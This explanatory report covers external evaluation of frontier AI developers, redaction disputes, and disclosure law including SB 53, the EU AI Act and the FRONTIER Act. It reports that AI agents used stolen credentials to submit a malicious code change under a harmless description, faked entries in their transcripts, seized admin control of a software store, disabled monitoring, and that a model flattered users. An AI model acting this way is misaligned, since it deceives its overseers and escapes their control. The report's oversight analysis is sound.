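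The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them free access to its models, and they used about $400,000 worth, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check.

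Some mistakes were serious. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but the AI model that analysed the transcript did not make the malice and deception clear. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable to the agents.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR says it flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

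The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they say this affected their drafting and editing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Such an agency does not need an invitation, so it has less reason to worry that a harsh report will keep it out of future investigations.

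### The promise of embedded evaluators

In his September essay on pacing AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic in which it promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. An evaluator whose parent company sells the developer's products may have more to lose from a damaging report than one without such ties.

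More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set out minimum conditions for outside evaluations: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

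Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate. Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, may have less freedom to publish than METR if Anthropic counts it as new. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

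Evaluators have some leverage if they are allowed to say that something is missing, because people can then ask about it. But readers still can't judge from that alone whether the gap was justified.

### Three dismissals

On 8 October, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers the week before. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of the 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning traces, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation.

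Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both men suspected they were really fired for their concern about safety.

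OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It did not publish details.

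The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something outside the agreed procedure, and a company can enforce that procedure selectively. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell which happened.

Whatever the reason for the firings, their effect on other staff matters because interviews are useful to an evaluator only if employees feel able to describe problems. The three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its relationship with METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

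### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation. The table compares these agreements with earlier ones. A dash means the cited coverage gives no length.

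| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers (February–March) | Risk of rogue deployments | One-month window | Internal models, raw traces, internal information | Companies could redact but not approve |
| METR at OpenAI (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks | – | Model with and without safeguards, raw traces | OpenAI had to approve |
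| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August) | Seven questions about the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, message board, nine researchers | OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic (August–October) | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress | About 11 weeks | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Anthropic could redact |
| Faculty at Anthropic (announced September) | Embedded evaluation | – | "Employee-like"; details unsettled in October | Unsettled in October |
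| METR at OpenAI (November) | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run | – | "Agreed access" | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November) | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, records of interventions | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI (November) | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | – | Approved models, documents and researchers | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact |
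| Goodfire at OpenAI (November) | Models during training | – | "Deep access" to models and systems | Will publish, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Four months is much better than the three days Apollo had to test Astra. Apollo's access to training data and records of interventions is also directly relevant to whether OpenAI would catch a misbehaving model.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessor's team and can choose which employees the team talks to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones concludes that this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

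METR had asked for more in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, which proposes three kinds of assessment. The alignment assessment would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. Ideally, METR wants access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was "less expansive" than this proposal.

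After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for letting investigators search training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, it suggested removing parts of the data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes, according to The Decoder. Such an experiment can show what caused a behaviour, whereas traces mostly show how the model described it. Outside evaluators can't run the experiment themselves because it requires the developer's training code and a lot of its computing power.

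### The first results from deeper access

On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though it was very unsure of that figure.

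The access led METR to a higher estimate of acceleration than Anthropic's. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7 times. With data from unreleased models, METR got 1.9 on the same kind of measure. METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

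Staff accounts were less useful for this purpose. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people had put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times, for reasons that readers cannot see.

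### Do trade secrets justify the redactions?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Publishing those details could therefore worsen the risk that METR was studying.

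That is a good reason not to print a working method in a public report, but a weaker one for leaving METR as the only outsider who can judge the evidence. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full version under the same duty of secrecy and say whether it supports the conclusions. The same arrangement would help with OpenAI's redactions. A hundred short passages of reasoning are far too few to train a rival model, but only someone who has read them can tell whether they reveal anything about how OpenAI trains its agents.

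Confidentiality has not kept evaluators from criticising developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and, after seeing non-public material, wrote that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The November finding is a weaker test of Anthropic's tolerance for unwelcome findings. It was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for a slowdown, but investors in the company's coming stock-market debut might well welcome faster progress.

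Trade secrets explain redactions better than they explain the other restrictions. A developer can protect its secrets by vetting evaluators for security, without choosing the evaluators or the employees they meet. It has a practical reason to suggest employees who know the subject, but an evaluator who may speak only to them is unlikely to hear from someone whose warning the company ignored.

Developers have similar control earlier, through the scope of an evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluator who starts from the company's claims may never reach problems those claims don't cover, such as agents leaving each other messages in a software store.

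### Who pays, and who is available?

Most of these restrictions exist because developers have more bargaining power than evaluators. An evaluator needs a developer's cooperation to do its work, while the developer can invite a different evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can "almost dictate terms".

METR runs on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. It has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Commercial evaluators may also depend on developers for income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs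 of fraud.

Under one proposal, developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion, and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

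The fund would remove a developer's power to hire a lenient assessor or stop paying a strict one. It would do less for METR, which depends on developers for access, not fees. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have sufficient access, but money alone cannot make a company provide it.

Money also cannot quickly produce experienced evaluators. METR appealed for funds in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR has since taken on two assessments at OpenAI, and it tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. If developers bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, each project will need its own staff.

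## What safety information must developers publish, and has competition weakened it?

Until 2025, developers published safety information under voluntary commitments. In spring 2025, while competing over reasoning models, some published it late or not at all. California and the European Union have since made part of this reporting compulsory. Neither requires a developer to publish raw reasoning traces, a model's architecture or its training method, although European regulators can demand the last two in confidence.

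### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. The commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, and set no deadline for the reports.

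At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the public benefit justified.

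### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, weeks before it published any safety results. It said the release was experimental and a report would follow when the model became generally available. Transformer notes that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Google may not have broken its White House commitment, since the wording did not require a report on the day of release.

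In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months for earlier ones. The newspaper said people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

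Faster tests can be just as good if a program replaces manual work, but some problems take time to notice. That spring OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, a problem its own tests had missed.

A report published on time can also be uninformative. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's biological-risk results for o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either, because the results came from multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for real laboratory skill.

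### Safety policies that mention rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

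Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had predicted in 2025 that companies would probably break their safety policies, "at least in spirit", if risks rose quickly.

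Both arguments are reasonable for a single company. If a rival has already released a dangerous capability, one developer's restraint protects the public less. But a clause like OpenAI's makes the strength of a promise depend on the least careful competitor. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If several developers have such clauses, the first to lower its standards gives the others a reason to reconsider theirs.

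Anthropic's condition may rarely be met. The median leader on Epoch's index stays in front for about seven weeks, which is short if fixing a safety problem takes months.

### Did competition cause the changes?

The two policy clauses are the best evidence that competition has weakened safety commitments, because they explicitly make a company's behaviour depend on what its rivals do. But they only permit a company to relax its commitments, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals to stop.

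The evidence that competition has caused late or missing safety reports is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival model to overtake o1 on Epoch's index, so Google had a strong reason to release it as soon as it could. Competition explains GPT-4.1 less well. OpenAI released that model without a system card, but two days later it published one with o3, which mattered far more in its competition with Google. If OpenAI were skipping safety reports to compete, it would have been more likely to skip the one for o3. It may have thought a report on a less important model wasn't worth the work.

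System cards have since become more detailed. The card for GPT-6 Astra even includes unflattering results on how well monitors can read its traces. Competition has therefore not caused a general decline in safety reporting, although companies now disclose less about training data and computation, according to Stanford's transparency index. Both trends make sense because a rival can learn more from a description of a model's training than from a list of its failures. Since January 2026, developers have also had a legal reason to publish safety information.

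### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later reinforcement learning. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o is at most half that threshold. The bill places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

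A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

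The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to defend under SB 53, which makes no exception for experimental releases. The law exempts a release only if a third party receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a chatbot offered to subscribers is unlikely to qualify. OpenAI's omission with GPT-4.1 would be harder to judge. The law defines frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them rather than by the company's opinion, and OpenAI does not publish that amount.

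The required disclosures do not include raw reasoning traces, architecture or training method. A developer must summarise its conclusion about a model's risks but does not have to show the traces behind that conclusion. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these do not explain how a model learned to reason.

Developers may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These exceptions matter less for reasoning models than they may appear to, because SB 53 does not require developers to disclose a model's architecture. OpenAI can therefore withhold Astra's architecture without invoking trade secrecy.

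California receives some safety information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this attention to internal use as expanding what companies have to do. State officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that they must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

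SB 53 also protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a serious danger. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the protection would not clearly cover a researcher like Korbak for what he told METR, even if he had described the kind of danger the law addresses.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Developers have 15 days to tell California about a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it did $1 billion of damage.

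One other category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had faked entries in their transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state could argue that this fits, but OpenAI could reply that the deception concerned a test score and did not make a catastrophe more likely.

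The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would define an incident more broadly, to include any loss of control, even if no one was injured. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, two days after noticing suspicious activity, which was within both deadlines.

The difference between the deadlines would have mattered more for the warning signs. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of its internal software store. If that counted as a loss of control, the federal bill would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack began. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and officials would have had three days to read the report and act on it before the attack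 began.

### What Europe can ask for in private

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure than SB 53, but mostly to regulators. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, main design choices and the computation used. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand this documentation but must protect trade secrets. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content.

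Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories, who include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, send the AI Office a safety report, with a general description of the model's architecture and training, before the model goes on sale. They publish a shortened version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

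The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can request documents and access to source code, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't mention reasoning traces, though the power to test a model may well extend to them. Architecture is a clearer case, because the AI Office could ask OpenAI whether Astra uses recurrent depth and OpenAI would have to answer, although outsiders might never learn of the request.

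### More states and more auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and lets them redact trade secrets, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly address how companies manage catastrophic risk, and neither requires them to publish reasoning traces or model designs. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. How much the audits reveal about closed models will depend on what auditors can insist on seeing and how much of their findings companies can keep from the public.

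California has started to prepare for a market in AI audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

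Registration can help a customer or regulator avoid an auditor with a conflict of interest, but it doesn't give an auditor access to a developer or settle what the auditor may say afterwards. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* reports that a March draft of the bill prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorisation. Such a rule may make companies more willing to share raw traces but leave the public with only the auditor's verdict.

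### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would give outsiders a legal right to see much more. Every frontier developer would publish a report like the one California requires. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need continuous assessment by a government-licensed organisation.

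The yearly audit checks only whether a company kept its promises, so one with a weak framework could pass. The licensed assessors would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, that is, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

These assessors would be entitled to access unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for the work. The bill doesn't mention reasoning traces or architecture. A developer that relies on reading traces to catch misbehaviour could hardly claim that assessors don't need them, but it might still resist sharing a model's design. The assessor would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

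The table compares the three main sets of rules.

| | Public | Regulator | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | No audit requirement |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training content; sometimes a shortened safety report | Architecture and training method on request; safety reports from signatories | Experts whom the Commission appoints |
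| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework, transparency report and redacted audits | Unredacted assessments on request, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Unredacted information "reasonably necessary" for the work |

The bill would let developers redact more from public documents than SB 53 does, because it adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction. A company could cite this ground to remove a description of how it monitors traces. But if a federal or participating state official thought a redaction in an assessment was too broad, a new Commerce Department under secretary for AI security would have 30 days to review it and could read the original. METR's readers have no such check on what Anthropic and OpenAI remove.

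Developers would still hire and pay their assessors, but the bill includes rules meant to limit the resulting pressure. Neither a company nor its yearly auditor could have a financial interest in the other, payment could not depend on the result, and licensed assessors would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Faculty, whose parent company promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, might struggle to show this independence.

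The bill is narrower than SB 53 on false statements. California prohibits any materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The bill penalises false statements only in particular documents, including the transparency report, the registration that large developers file with the government, and the reports that the very largest must submit after each assessment. For the transparency report, the penalty applies only if the developer knew that the statement was inaccurate or misleading.

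It would also displace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws it would displace. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but states could no longer add requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports, such as a requirement to give evaluators raw traces.

OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is consistent with its interests, since a requirement that also applies to its rivals puts it at less of a competitive disadvantage than a promise it keeps alone. For the same reason, legislation is a better answer than voluntary commitments to the problem that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy clauses address.

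In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI that helps to build new AI. The current Congress ends in early January, so an unfinished bill would have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

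### An accord without penalties

For now, the only federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it.

The accord may still have had some effect. When OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. But OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, and it negotiated the terms of access itself.

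### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, without needing a new AI law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing amount to a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

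Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He calls the attack one of 80 known incidents, a figure that comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts losses of control, which were not necessarily all cyberattacks.

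The complaint also alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Yet Bonta relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

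OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its own models. But it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what the company said before the attack and what it knew at the time.

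The case could make developers more cautious about publishing. A company that investigates its failures and describes them in detail gives prosecutors more evidence than one that looks less closely. Compulsory reporting would reduce that disadvantage by making every developer disclose the same kinds of incident. A company that stays silent also takes a legal risk if its internal records contradict reassuring claims it has made.

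The financial penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, but a different count could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and is seeking a court order requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

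If the FRONTIER Act became law, it would probably not block such a case, because, according to its sponsors' summary, it would preserve state laws that apply to businesses in general. A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that disclosure laws don't cover. If this case goes ahead, California could seek internal records, including the agents' raw traces, to show what OpenAI knew, although a judge could keep trade secrets under seal.
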